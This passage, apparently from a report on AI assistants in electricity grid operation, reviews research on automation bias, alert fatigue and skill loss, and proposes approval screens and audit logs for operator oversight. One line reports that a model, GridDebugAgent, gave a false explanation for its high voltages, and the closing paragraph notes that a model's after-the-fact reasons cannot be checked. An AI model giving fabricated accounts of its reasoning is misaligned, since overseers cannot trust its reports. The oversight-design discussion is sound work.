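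Experience seems to help people resist wrong suggestions from a computer, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

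Students have shown the same tendency in a task closer to a control room. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed to both groups, students with the aid noticed it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

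Grid operators may do better than any of these groups, because they know their own network and practise on simulators. They may also do worse, because they can't tell from a list of voltages whether a power flow is right, whereas a radiologist can look again at the image. A long run of correct results from a solver would also give the operator good reason to trust the next one.

The gate should stop impossible schedules and unsupported figures, so most of the errors left for the operator to catch will be correct answers to a question the user didn't ask. In the Greek tests, for instance, the model proposed removing one line when the user had asked about two. An operator can catch this without a power-flow calculation if the screen shows the request next to the proposal.

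Adding a second approver is another option. If each person independently missed 40% of wrong proposals, together they would miss 16%. But people rarely check independently when the second can see that the first has approved, and at La Milesse both checkers missed the typing error. The EU law requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications, but it has no such rule for electricity.

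### Repeated requests and lost practice

People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied records of computer alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. A tired operator might approve every request instead of ignoring it, but in both cases the person does whatever clears the message fastest. The study was observational, so busier or more complicated visits may explain part of the drop.

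One reason to ask for approval sparingly is that operators may start to approve requests by habit. The Greek assistant requires approval for line-outage simulations, which do not affect the grid. An operator who confirms 30 of them in a shift may approve the next request just as quickly, even if it would open a real line. A utility could let simulations run freely within a computing budget and keep the separate approval step, with its single-use token, for write tools.

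Evidence on lost skill is newer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres adopted it, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, and changes in workload or patients could account for some of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and doing their normal work.

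Operators of reliable systems get little practice at catching errors. Suppose an operator reviews 20 proposals a shift for 200 shifts a year, and one proposal in 1,000 is wrong. The operator will see about four wrong proposals a year out of 4,000. A manager could learn almost nothing from a record of no rejections, since it could mean that the system made no mistakes or that the operator had stopped reading.

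One remedy is to plant wrong proposals that the software can't execute, much as airport scanners insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. If an operator rejects 15 of 20 planted proposals, the utility has a rough measure of how often the approval step catches errors. Regular shifts without the assistant would maintain the manual skills that CISA and its partners want operators to retain.

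### An approval screen for one proposal

Suppose line 12 has tripped and line 7 is at 104% of its limit. The assistant proposes reducing the output of a generator, G3. A minimal prompt would read "Reduce G3 by 30 MW to relieve line 7?" with two buttons. The operator can agree or disagree, but has almost nothing to base the choice on. A more informative screen might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
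|---|---|
| Original request | "Bring line 7 within its limit without cutting off customers" |
| Exact action | Reduce G3 from 180 to 150 MW; approval expires in two minutes |
| Inputs | Measurements from 6:02 pm; two substations missing, estimated from 5:45 pm |
| Margins | Line 7 falls to 97% of its limit; lowest voltage 0.96 per unit, against a minimum of 0.95 |
| Assumptions | Winter limit for line 7; the twin's line loadings have been wrong by up to 5 percentage points |
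| Alternatives | Reduce G5 by 45 MW, which brings line 7 to 91% and costs €900 more an hour; or take no action, which leaves it at 104% |

Operators need to see the margins and the assumptions together. At 97%, line 7 seems to be within its limit, but if the twin's estimate is 5 points too low, the true figure is 102%. The alternative with G5 would reach 96% at worst. An operator who saw only "97%, all limits satisfied" would probably approve the cheaper action without realising that it might push line 7 over its limit.

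Fixed code should fill in every row from the tools' output and the stored request, for the same reason that the Greek assistant inserts its own numbers. The alternatives come from extra solver runs, which take little time on a small network. The error range takes more work because engineers must keep comparing the twin with measurements from the real grid. If nobody has done this, the screen should show that the error is unknown.

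The model's written explanation is less useful than these facts. CISA and its partners suggest asking AI systems to document how they reach decisions, but say it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. A language model can give a false reason for correct numbers, as GridDebugAgent did when explaining its high voltages.

The order in which information appears may matter too. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as having them make their own choice first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. The 199 participants were online crowd workers choosing which ingredient to replace to lower a meal's carbohydrates, so the study is weak evidence about grid operators. A utility could still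 try asking operators to pick a remedy before showing them the assistant's choice, at least for decisions that can wait a minute. If a line will trip within seconds, there is no time for an approval screen, and the protection system has to respond.

### Utilities in late 2026

Utilities have mostly started with less sensitive work. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI helps utilities forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. An opinion article in Power Magazine similarly describes slow adoption of uses that pose little risk to operations.

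Plans are more ambitious than this. Utility Dive's *Utilities see AI as tool for grid modernization but lack expertise* reports a National Grid Partners survey in which 42% of utilities planned targeted AI deployments within two years. That figure includes all kinds of AI, and the plans may not lead to working systems. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is also funding tools to speed up connection studies and support grid operators in real time.

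Utility staff want to be able to question the output of such tools. T&D World's *Utility Leaders Say Trust, Integration and Human Oversight Will Determine AI Adoption* describes a 2026 industry panel where speakers stressed that a utility must understand why an AI system has flagged a possible defect before sending out a crew.

One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken and why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits a wider problem that Piernot describes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* The organisation that must explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. If a utility's assistant runs on a supplier's servers, for instance, the supplier may have the only copy of the prompts. CISA and its partners advise owners to settle data storage and audit rights in the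 contract.

Some of the expert's three questions are easier to answer than others for a solver-and-gate system. A log of each tool call, with its arguments and raw output, shows what the system read and did. If the utility also keeps the network data and the solver version, an engineer can rerun the calculation and should get the same number. The log can't show why the model chose line 21 instead of line 12. If asked afterwards, the model would produce a plausible reason, but nobody could check it against the solver.
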